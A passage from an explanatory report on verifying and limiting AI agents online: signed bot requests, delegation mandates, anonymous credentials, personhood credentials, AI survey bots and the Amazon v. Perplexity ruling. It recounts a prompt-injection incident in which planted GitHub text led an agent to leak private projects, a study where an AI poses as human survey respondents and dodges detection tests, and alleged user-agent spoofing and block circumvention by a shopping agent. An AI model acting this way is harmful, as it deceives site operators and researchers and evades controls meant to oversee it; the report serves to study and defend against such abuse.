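Sites already do something similar with internet addresses and the names that browsers and bots give themselves. But a signature is much harder to fake. Anyone can copy a name, and operators who rent servers often share internet addresses with strangers.

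The minimum signature covers surprisingly little of the request:

| Part of the request | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|
| The site's name | Yes |
| The address of the operator's key | Yes |
| Time of signing and expiry | Yes |
| The page requested | Only if the operator chooses |
| Whether the request reads or submits data | Only if the operator chooses |
| The data submitted | Only if the operator adds a fingerprint of it |
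| The user | No |

Someone who stole a minimal signature from a request for a seating plan could attach it to a ticket order on the same site until it expired. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The thief would still need Maria's token to buy anything on her account, which is a good reason for sites not to treat the signature as permission. Meunier and Major also separate the two in their draft, where a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. It doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the site should grant the request.

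The signature also doesn't identify Maria. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, rules out authenticating the end user, and the draft advises against keys that belong to individual people because sites could use them for tracking. This protects privacy but makes it hard to limit requests fairly. If a million people use one company's agent, a site that allows 1,000 requests an hour from that company's address will soon turn Maria away because of other people's requests. Giotsas and Fayed found the same problem with shared internet addresses. A ticket seller can avoid this problem by also checking Maria's account, but a newspaper with no accounts can't.

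Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself by signing its requests, but it gives a site no way to detect agents that don't. The large majority of requests are still unsigned, and under the draft, a site that receives one "has learned nothing about the sender", including whether the sender is human. The charter also excludes methods for telling unsigned bots from people.

### Adoption and the IETF's progress

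South reports that Browserbase, which provides infrastructure for agents, has worked on Web Bot Auth with Cloudflare and the web-hosting company Vercel. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a companion draft, has authors from Cloudflare and Amazon. Some operators already sign their requests, since the main draft explains how to handle an older format that they still send. None of this shows what share of agents sign their requests or how many sites treat signed requests better.

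The standard is running late. The charter set an April 2026 deadline for sending finished specifications to the IETF's leadership for approval. But the group only adopted the main text as an official working draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

Part of the reason may be disagreement about the purpose. At a November meeting in Montréal, several participants wanted the group to define the problem before discussing solutions (IETF, 2025). One of them expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. Another, Jonathan Hoyland, warned that anyone could publish somebody else's public key at their own address. To prevent this, the September draft recommends that the address also supply a signature made with each key, which someone who had only copied the public key couldn't produce.

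Eric Rescorla, who was among those asking for a clearer definition of the problem, has since proposed an alternative. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) aims to let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit its rate, without linking a request to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) agenda for July gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each. The proposal belongs with Privacy Pass and other anonymous credentials, which can show that a visitor is within its limits but deliberately leave out who the visitor is, so they serve a different purpose from a log.

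### Recording the label and deciding by it

Some researchers want more disclosure than Web Bot Auth provides. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* argues that third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the necessary permissions. South, writing for the OpenID Foundation, similarly argues for delegation tokens that identify the user and the agent separately.

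*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* supports this with the example of a doctor who uses an AI agent in a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with ordinary credentials, so the portal gives it every record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitation, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

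This is a good argument for describing agents accurately, but the warning was needed because the agent couldn't process video, not because it was an AI. A human assistant working only from transcripts would have needed the same warning, while an agent that could process video would not.

The stronger argument for recording the label is that it helps investigators after something goes wrong, even if it never affects what the claims service allows. Investigators who think a person filed the taxi claim will look for a motive, but if they know that an AI filed it, they will look for planted text in the invoice and check whether other copies of the same model filed similar claims.

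A company can build this separation into its software. South recommends the established practice of using one component to intercept each request and another to decide whether to allow it. The first could log "AI agent" but pass only the identities, scope and limits to the second. An auditor could then confirm that the label hadn't affected the decision, unless the rules mentioned particular agents by name.

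Without such a design, a label introduced for record-keeping can easily become a reason to refuse access. *Web Bot Auth*, Nottingham's presentation of the original case for signed requests, lists sites' access decisions and the sources of identity among the points where control of the web might become concentrated. South foresees a "two-tiered web" in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. If people can still browse anonymously on such a web, sites will need an error-prone detector to tell them from anonymous agents.

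Verifying whom an agent serves can also reduce that person's privacy. A bank needs to know the customer for a transfer anyway, but Maria can read a newspaper's free articles without giving her name. If her agent had to give it, using an agent would be less private than reading in person. South acknowledges this tension and suggests credentials that prove one fact, such as permission to read medical data, without revealing the rest. Unless the law requires naming the principal, an actor-neutral site would ask an agent for its principal's name only where it would ask a human visitor for theirs.

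### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan proposed a more complete system in November 2026. It adapts passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key for each site, usually held in secure hardware. The browser makes sure each key works only at its own site. Standard passkeys don't suit agents because a person has to touch a sensor or do something similar at every login.

The proposal keeps an agent's keys in a separate program, the authenticator, which the agent can't read or alter:

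1. Maria uses her own passkey to sign a mandate. It lists the services and actions that the agent may use, when the mandate expires, and which actions need her fresh approval.
2. The agent asks to take an action. The software that launched the agent, rather than the AI model, tells the authenticator which site the agent has connected to.
3. The authenticator compares the request with the mandate and refuses anything outside it.
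4. For a routine action, it signs the request. For a risky one, it first sends a description to Maria's phone, and her approval covers that action only.
5. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

Each signed request records whether the agent is acting within its mandate and whether a person approved this action. This lets the system require a person's approval where a human decision matters, without guessing whether the actor is human. If the agent hands work to another agent, the second agent's mandate cannot be broader than the first's.

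The authenticator also logs every request it signs or refuses. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, and each signed request carries the latest fingerprint to the service that receives it. If an employee later deleted an entry, the remaining log wouldn't match the fingerprints held by other companies. Records of actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, are less certain, because the authenticator depends on the agent's own software to report them.

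Ganesan tested the idea on paper against five real incidents. In one from 2025, someone planted instructions in a public GitHub project, and an agent that read them copied private projects into public view. The agent could do this because a single token covered everything the user could reach, and a mandate limited to the public project would have stopped it. In another incident that year, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to help with the search. Keys locked in hardware wouldn't have been in the files the packages searched.

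Nobody has built the full system yet, so there are no measurements of how often it would fail or how many approvals people would have to give. The system also couldn't prevent misuse within the mandate. An agent with permission to file expense claims could still file the false taxi claim, although the log would show that the agent filed it and that Maria didn't approve it individually.

NIST is still gathering comments on its 2026 agent identity draft and has not issued a standard for which of these records a company should keep.

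### The cryptography underneath

All these records depend on signatures that nobody can forge. An attacker who stole a signing key, or found a weakness in the mathematics behind it, could create a mandate in Maria's name, and the log would show that she had approved it.

Stopping the misuse of a stolen key can take time. In Web Bot Auth, an operator can only remove the key from its published address, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that a site may keep accepting signatures made with it until the site's stored copy expires. Operators can replace keys and adopt new algorithms, but old records are harder to repair, because once forgery becomes possible, a signature dated 2026 could be genuine or a later fake. A copy held by another company since 2026 would help settle the question, which is another reason to spread evidence of a log among several parties.

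### Why a named principal may not be liable

The spread of these credentials shows that companies can record who acted for whom, at least inside one organization, but not that the person in the record will be held liable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so. They are promoting their own system, which would register each agent to an identified person or company, but the distinction holds without it.

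For example, the delegation entry for the false taxi claim shows that Maria's agent filed it under her authority. Her employer might hold her responsible because she is supposed to supervise the agent. It might accept the loss because it chose the agent and told staff to use it. Or it might try to recover the $90 from the company that supplied the agent. The log is useful evidence in all three cases, but it doesn't determine who should bear the loss.

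Courts can also assign responsibility without any such record. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That year, in *Mobley v Workday*, a US court let a job applicant pursue the claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. A delegation token for that software might have listed the employer as principal and the software as actor, and left out the supplier that the applicant was suing.

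## Anonymous credentials, and permissions reserved for people

A log that names a principal is useful when somebody wants to recover lost money, but most visits to a website don't lead to a dispute. When Maria's agent reads a free newspaper article, the newspaper mainly wants to stop any one reader from copying thousands of articles. It could do this without learning her name if it had some other way to count her requests.

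### Cloudflare's trilemma

According to Cloudflare, a system for controlling access to the web can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. "Decentralised" means no central body decides who can take part, and "accountable" means people who abuse a site face consequences.

| Combination | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | Ordinary browsing | A blocked visitor can return under a new account |
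| Decentralised and accountable | "Log in with" buttons | Visitors have to register, and a third party learns which sites they use |
| Anonymous and accountable | No widely deployed system | Somebody has to set and enforce the rules |

Cloudflare finds the closest precedent for the last row in the certificate system that lets browsers check a website's identity. Shared rules in that system hold servers accountable, but there is no equivalent for visitors.

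Cloudflare doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, and how severe it is depends on what accountability has to include. A site has to recognise a person later to enforce a permanent ban, but anonymous credentials are enough to limit each reader to ten articles a day, because that only requires counting. Cloudflare also calls decentralisation mandatory for the open web, while admitting that it doesn't yet fully know how to build a decentralised system.

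### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass, a kind of anonymous credential, already works at large scale. Cloudflare has supported it since 2019 and handles billions of its tokens a day, mainly for privacy relay services, which hide people's IP addresses. The IETF's standards for it include RFC 9576, which describes an architecture that lets a site check visitors without learning anything unique to each one, and RFC 9578, which specifies how to issue the tokens.

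An earlier draft, IETF's *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023), defines four roles:

- The client wants access. Here it is Maria's browser or her agent.
- The origin is the site that accepts tokens, such as the newspaper.
- The attester checks something about the client, such as whether it has solved a puzzle.
- The issuer signs tokens for clients that pass the attester's check.

The issuer must not be able to recognise a token when the client later spends it. A blind signature can ensure this by having the issuer sign a number that the client has disguised. In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 33, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 33 is kept. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public power, 3.

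1. The client picks 5 as its token number and 2 as its disguise. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The issuer signs the 7. Since 7⁷ leaves 28, it returns 28.
3. The client divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 14.
4. The newspaper receives the token number 5 and the signature 14. Since 14³ leaves 5, the signature is valid.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the newspaper saw only 5 and 14. A different disguise could have turned another token number into the same 7, so the issuer and the newspaper can't match their records by comparing them. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long. The newspaper might still recognise Maria by her internet address, her cookies or the timing of her visits.

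This procedure works the same way for humans and AI, but the attester's check might not. If the attester requires a CAPTCHA, the token depends on a test that AI models often pass. If it requires an account in good standing, people and AI agents can qualify on the same terms.

Cloudflare describes two main limits of Privacy Pass. If an issuer gives a client 100 tokens and the client starts abusing a site after the first few, nobody can cancel the rest, because nobody can tell which ones belong to that client. Each token also works only once, so a client that makes many requests needs many tokens. A further problem is that sites have no way to tell an issuer that its tokens are going to abusive clients, which makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust.

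### Request budgets

Cloudflare is helping develop two successors, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT). Suppose the newspaper allows each reader ten requests a day.

With ARC, Maria's client gets a single credential that it can use ten times. For each request, the client picks an unused number from 1 to 10 and combines it with the credential, the newspaper's name and the date to produce a tag. It also proves that the number is in that range without revealing the number. The tags look unrelated to one another, but using a number twice produces the same tag twice. An eleventh request would have to repeat a tag, so the newspaper would refuse it.

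With ACT, the client holds a token with a balance that the newspaper can't see. To make a request, the client hands over the token and proves that the balance is large enough for the request. The newspaper records the old token's serial number so nobody can spend it again, and returns a new token with the remaining balance. *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow* (Meunier, 2026) specifies this kind of return message from a site to a client.

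| Request | Cost | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an article | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Search the archive | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Attack the login page | 1 | 6 | 0, because the newspaper returns no new token |

In the last row, the newspaper cancels the client's remaining credits without knowing whose they were. With ARC, a client doesn't need a new token for each request, but only ACT lets a site cut off one client early. Even with ACT, the newspaper can react only to a request that looks abusive by itself. It can't detect a pattern across 50 harmless-looking requests, because it can't tell that they came from the same client.

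These budgets also solve the problem of copied agents, because Maria and every copy of her agent draw on the same ten requests. But someone with 500 credentials still gets 500 budgets, so somebody has to limit how many credentials each principal can obtain.

### Anonymous bot authentication

In their July 2026 draft, Rescorla and Barnes give that job to organizations called anchors:

1. A bot registers with an anchor, which might require proof of a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. The anchor gives the bot an endorsement.
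2. When the bot first visits a site, it proves that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The proof includes a number that stays the same for that endorsement, site and time period, so the bot can't enrol twice in the same period.
3. The site gives the bot a credential with a usage limit, which could be an ACT token.
4. The bot uses the credential for its later requests.

The site learns which anchor endorsed the bot but not which bot it is, so it has to give every bot from that anchor the same limit.

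| What a site can do | What a site gives up |
|---|---|
| Limit each bot's requests | Allow lists and deny lists of particular bots |
| Require bots to meet a condition, such as being run by a nonprofit | Auditing what a particular bot has done |
| Accept bots that share or change internet addresses | Building up a reputation for each bot |
| Show bots different content from people, with suitable anchors | Confirming that a service working for the site is genuine |

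Signed requests from named operators would support most of the abilities in the right-hand column. Rescorla and Barnes give up these abilities to make it harder for sites to discriminate against individual bots. A site could get something close to an allow list by using many anchors with different policies, but each bot would then be anonymous within a smaller group.

The last item on the left shows that an anonymous system isn't necessarily actor-neutral. An endorsement identifies its holder as a bot if the anchor that issued it registers only bots, but not if the anchor also registers people.

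Bots can also get around the limits by sharing credentials. Suppose two sites each allow 1,000 requests a day per credential, and Alice's bot needs only the first site while Bob's needs only the second. If the bots share credentials, each can make 2,000 requests a day at the site it needs. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this weakness, and they also acknowledge that a bot could obtain several credentials if registration were easy. They describe the draft as a work in progress that hasn't yet had significant security analysis.

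### Personhood credentials

A $100 registration fee might be enough to limit crawlers, but it would be a poor way to allocate votes. Some permissions belong to people, one each. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation, according to Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*. A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which person. Adler and colleagues set two requirements:

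- An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and takes steps against theft and transfer.
- The holder has a separate pseudonym at each site. Sites and issuers can't link these pseudonyms, even if they work together.

A government could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. A site could then check that a visitor has a credential and hasn't already used it to open an account there. If the site suspended her, she couldn't use the same credential to open another account. The design assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break the cryptography. The second assumption is true only while the chosen algorithms remain secure.

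Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single issuer controls access. But if a site accepts five issuers and each gives Maria a credential, she can open five accounts. A scalper who wants 500 accounts then needs credentials from at least 100 people, compared with 500 people if the site accepts only one issuer.

The largest related system that Adler and colleagues mention is World, then called Worldcoin, which announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Another, Proof of Humanity, had about 17,000 members in 2022, and British Columbia's government was issuing a similar credential. Adler and colleagues didn't assess whether the existing systems met their two requirements. World added tools for banks in October 2026. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, advertises them as "100% human, ID-checked", according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online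 behavioural research*. Prolific's check addresses the same worry but relies on identity documents rather than an anonymous proof.

### Lending a credential to an AI

Maria can open an account with her personhood credential and then give the account to an AI. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI that runs a romance scam. They also expect that if a site doesn't limit how often each credential can be used, there will be "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for bots. Issuers can require holders to verify themselves again periodically, but Maria could do that and return the account to the AI a minute later.

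A personhood credential therefore limits how many accounts a person can have, but it doesn't prove who is using them. The limit deters abuse when borrowing a credential costs more than the borrower would gain from it. Suppose people will lend a credential for $20 and each credential allows four tickets. Borrowing then adds $5 to the cost of a ticket, which won't deter a scalper who expects to make $100 on each. The same $20 fee would deter someone who wants 10,000 free trials worth $2 each.

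| Permission | What the rule requires | What happens if people lend credentials to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial or ticket allowance | A limit for each person | The limit holds, but people can sell their share |
| Vote or public comment | One per person, expressing that person's choice | The count is right, but the choice may be someone else's |
| Survey | A person's own answers | The answers are worthless, or at least misleading |
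| Approval of an agent's action | A person's judgement | The approval shows nothing about what a person thought |

Voting falls between the other cases. If Maria tells her agent how to vote and it submits her choice, the result is the same as if she had voted herself. If she sells her credential, the total still contains one vote per person, but the buyer chooses her vote. Polling booths reduce this risk because a buyer can't watch what the voter does, but a credential that can be used at home doesn't offer that protection.

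Lending a credential to an AI agent is useful when the agent's principal is honest. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for their agents, so that a marketplace would know a real person stood behind each agent and could suspend that person's credential after abuse. The marketplace could also recognise when several agents belonged to the same person, such as a seller using fake bidders to raise a price. Actor-neutral limits depend on principals being scarce, and these credentials would keep them scarce without anyone having to determine whether Maria or her agent was acting. An anonymous credential wouldn't help a cheated buyer sue, however, because a lawsuit requires a named defendant.

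### AI survey respondents

Surveys are the clearest case where it matters whether the actor is human. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. Each time, the program gave the model an invented person to play, with an age, education, income, political party and home state, and kept a record of the model's earlier answers. The only other instructions were a general prompt of about 500 words.

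The model made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks. Researchers also try to catch AI with tasks that few people can do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly or writing code in an old programming language. The model avoided this trap by declining 97.7% of those tasks. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete, while a typical one pays $1.50.

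Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents. A one-point lead in a poll of that size is 16 people, so 17 extra respondents who all favour the other candidate would reverse it. Reversing the lead in each of the seven polls would have taken between 10 and 52 fake respondents. They would first have had to get into the polls, which is easiest where anyone can sign up and probably impossible where pollsters recruit by postal address.

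To save time, Westwood had the model generate its answers without the part of the program that imitates human typing and mouse movements. The 99.8% result is therefore evidence that the answers looked human, but not that the program's behaviour on the page did.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding code, although Westwood shared the code that generates answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

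The best evidence about real platforms comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people in person and kept the five that caught many agents but few people. They then used those five on respondents from seven platforms and on AI agents:

| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
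|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Six agents built to evade tests their designers hadn't seen | 100% |
| One agent built with full knowledge of the tests | 0% (four tests) |

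Typing patterns detected agents most reliably, and Westwood's main trials left them out. The one agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. At current prices it can't make a profit, but a government that wanted to influence a poll might be willing to pay.

Prolific's rate wasn't significantly different from the rate for people tested in person. The higher rates aren't direct counts of AI agents, because people who paste in text or look up answers can also fail. A study funded by Prolific found fewer suspicious responses, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The lead author, who works for Prolific, thinks the flagged responses mostly came from old-fashioned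 scripts, because their quality was much worse than that of AI chatbots. But the study used participants with good approval ratings, and Westwood points out that outside researchers can't check Prolific's detector.

Identity checks wouldn't solve the problem. Westwood says they could confirm that a person starts a survey but not that the same person finishes it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but the ID check couldn't show whose words they were pasting. People can also sell their accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale.

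Researchers therefore have a good reason to use detectors, and a detector's mistakes do less harm here than at a ticket seller because a researcher can leave out a suspicious response and still pay the participant. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical (2.33 on average) than people tested in person did (0.86). After the researchers removed responses that failed the tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Removing flagged responses could still bias a survey if some groups fail the tests more often than others.

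### Human approval and its fatigue

Companies often require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. An approval has the same weakness as a personhood credential. It shows that someone or something pressed a button, but not that a person considered the request. Maria could let software press the button for her. Requiring her to touch a key would make that harder, but she could still touch it without reading the screen.

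Deville describes a 1Password tool that logs AI agents in to websites without showing them the password. The tool asks a person to approve every use, which encourages the mechanical approvals that Surapani and colleagues warned about. Andor Kesselman, who co-chairs an industry group on AI agents, told Deville that a job spent clicking "approve, approve, approve" would be "completely dystopian". Deville relies on interviews and argument, and does not measure how often tired people approve something harmful.

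Deville's estimate implies that a company might run 30 agent instances a day per employee. If each instance made five requests, an employee would get 150 a day, or one every 3.2 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Suppose she has time to read only ten properly and approves the rest automatically. If she picks the ten at random, she will read about 7% of the harmful requests. If the system sends her only the ten riskiest, she will read whatever share of the harmful requests those ten include, say 80%. The remaining 140 requests would need limits that don't depend on her review.

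An employer could also test whether staff review requests before approving them by occasionally including a fake one that they should refuse. If most people approve it, their approvals are not evidence of review, and the employer would do better to lower the agent's limits or require a second person's approval for the few irreversible actions.

### Who gets left out

Credentials can't enforce a limit if anyone can get as many as they want, but restricting them will leave some people without one. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may have trouble getting or keeping a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Even a voluntary system can pressure everyone to join, because once most honest users vouch for their agents, sites may be suspicious of agents without a credential.

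Cloudflare raises a similar objection to its own proposals. A token that now proves someone solved a puzzle could later be used to prove that they have an approved device or an Apple or Google account. Sites that required such proofs would exclude people with older devices or less common software. Cloudflare wants to go ahead anyway because sites already restrict access through browser fingerprints, forced logins and blocks on shared IP addresses. An explicit proof at least lets people see what a site requires.

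As a safeguard, Cloudflare proposes asking whether anyone, anywhere, could build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. If approval from particular device manufacturers becomes the only workable proof, Cloudflare says, "we should stop". This is a good test for device requirements, but it doesn't cover other barriers to access. A personhood credential that works on a homemade computer but requires a passport would pass and still exclude a refugee without one. Cloudflare also doesn't say who would decide that a system had failed, or how they would make sites stop using it.

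Adler and colleagues suggest making personhood credentials an optional way to get extra features rather than a condition of basic service. A newspaper, for example, could let everyone read a few articles and give credential holders a larger allowance. A ticket seller with far more applicants than seats can't offer everyone a basic service, so it would need another way for people without credentials to apply, such as in person at the box office.

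## How a court decided who is acting: Amazon v. Perplexity

When Maria lets an AI agent use her account at an online shop, the shop may not have agreed to it. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon says that an agent needs Amazon's approval as well as the customer's to enter a customer's account. Perplexity, an AI company that makes a web browser called Comet, says customers can choose the software they use to reach their own accounts.

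On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled for Perplexity at an early stage of the case. No federal appeals court had previously considered how US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers, so the anti-hacking claims against Perplexity would probably fail whether or not Amazon had given permission. It didn't decide whose permission counts.

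### Amazon's warnings and the lawsuit

The dispute began with an earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro", which bought goods for paying subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon alleges that it contacted Perplexity about the product on 19 November 2024, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), complained that customers could have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. He wrote that Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

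In early August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's AI agent, called the Assistant, shopping in customers' accounts. Every browser sends websites a short description of itself, known as a user-agent string, and Amazon says Comet sent Google Chrome's. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent. When Perplexity refused, Amazon set up a technical block. Kaba alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block. Amazon complained again in September, sent Kaba's letter on 31 October, and sued on 4 November.

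No court has tried these allegations, but the Ninth Circuit's account of the background includes two of the main points, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would reveal the agent.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Both are criminal laws that also let victims sue. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant before trial. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Search Engine Land reported. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from password-protected parts of Amazon and told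 the company to destroy the data it had collected there.

The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days so Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit, which put it on hold for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### How the Assistant shops

Suppose Maria is signed in to Amazon in Comet and wants a kettle for under $40. On the Ninth Circuit's description of the system, the purchase goes like this:

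1. Maria asks the Assistant to find the kettle.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant follows them in Maria's browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon from her computer.
5. Amazon sends the next page to her browser, and the Assistant takes another screenshot.

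Perplexity's servers help decide what happens in Maria's account, but they never contact Amazon's servers. One could reasonably say either that Maria enters Amazon with Perplexity's help or that Perplexity enters through Maria's browser. Amazon argued that Perplexity enters. According to HaystackID, Amazon said that the Assistant works by itself like an efficient human shopper and that Perplexity's servers direct it.

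According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker said a law from 1986 wasn't really built for AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

### Why the court said that Maria was the one entering

To win a CFAA claim of this kind, Amazon has to show that Perplexity:

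- intentionally accessed a computer;
- did so without authorization, or went beyond its authorization;
- obtained information by doing so;
- obtained it from a "protected computer", which includes computers used in interstate commerce;
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The panel's analysis ended with the question of access. It held that access under the CFAA means entering a computer system or part of one, and that the law punishes "whoever" does so intentionally. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

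That alone doesn't clear Perplexity. Someone who breaks in with a tool is still responsible, and the legal definition of "whoever" that the panel cited includes companies. The panel therefore had to decide whether Maria or Perplexity was using the tool. It chose Maria because her browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's computers.

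The "speaks for" rule in access-control theory leads to much the same answer. According to Amazon, Comet's requests looked like requests from Maria using Chrome, which is impersonation rather than delegation. The ruling attributes the access to Maria whether Comet impersonated her or acted as her delegate.

### The earlier cases

Four earlier decisions shaped the argument:

| Decision | What happened | What the court held |
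|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016) | A company kept using Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop | The company broke the CFAA |
| *Van Buren v. United States* (Supreme Court, 2021) | Someone entitled to use a computer system used it for an improper purpose | This did not exceed authorized access |
| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (Ninth Circuit, 2022) | A company copied publicly available data from LinkedIn | This was not access without authorization |
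| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (district court, 2022) | A browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users | The extension did not access Meta's servers |

*Power Ventures* was Amazon's best precedent, and the facts look similar. Users had agreed, the site had objected in writing and set up a block, and the company had carried on. Kaba quoted the court's warning in that case that "technological gamesmanship" doesn't excuse someone whose permission has ended. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney's ruling extended to AI agents the principle that a site can withdraw a company's access even if the site's users still want the company to have it.

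The Ninth Circuit didn't overrule *Power Ventures*, but pointed out that most of that decision concerned authorization. The judges in that case had assumed, without much analysis, that Power had accessed Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook. Comet's requests, by contrast, pass through the user's computer.

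The Assistant does more than the extension in *BrandTotal*, which only collected what was already on the user's screen. But neither company's servers contacted the site for this work, and the law firm Ropes & Gray says the court treated that fact as decisive.

*Van Buren* gave the panel its definition of access, and *hiQ* described the CFAA as a law against intrusion. *Van Buren* also warned against reading the CFAA in a way that would make it a crime merely to break a website's terms. The panel had the same worry about Comet's users. If the Assistant's shopping was a crime, Maria might be guilty of helping, although she had only asked it to buy a kettle through her own account. US courts read a truly ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour (the "rule of lenity"), and the panel did so here.

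The California law posed a harder question because it defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer. Perplexity arguably causes input to Amazon's servers whenever it tells the browser what to click. The panel reasoned that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. This is the least convincing step in the opinion, because a company can cause a connection without making the connection itself.

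The panel also found that the other requirements for an injunction favoured Perplexity. It called Amazon's complaint about a worse shopping experience abstract, and noted that customers who had chosen the Assistant would blame it for any problems. Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the security risks the company alleged. The judges wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

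### Amazon on consent, security and identification

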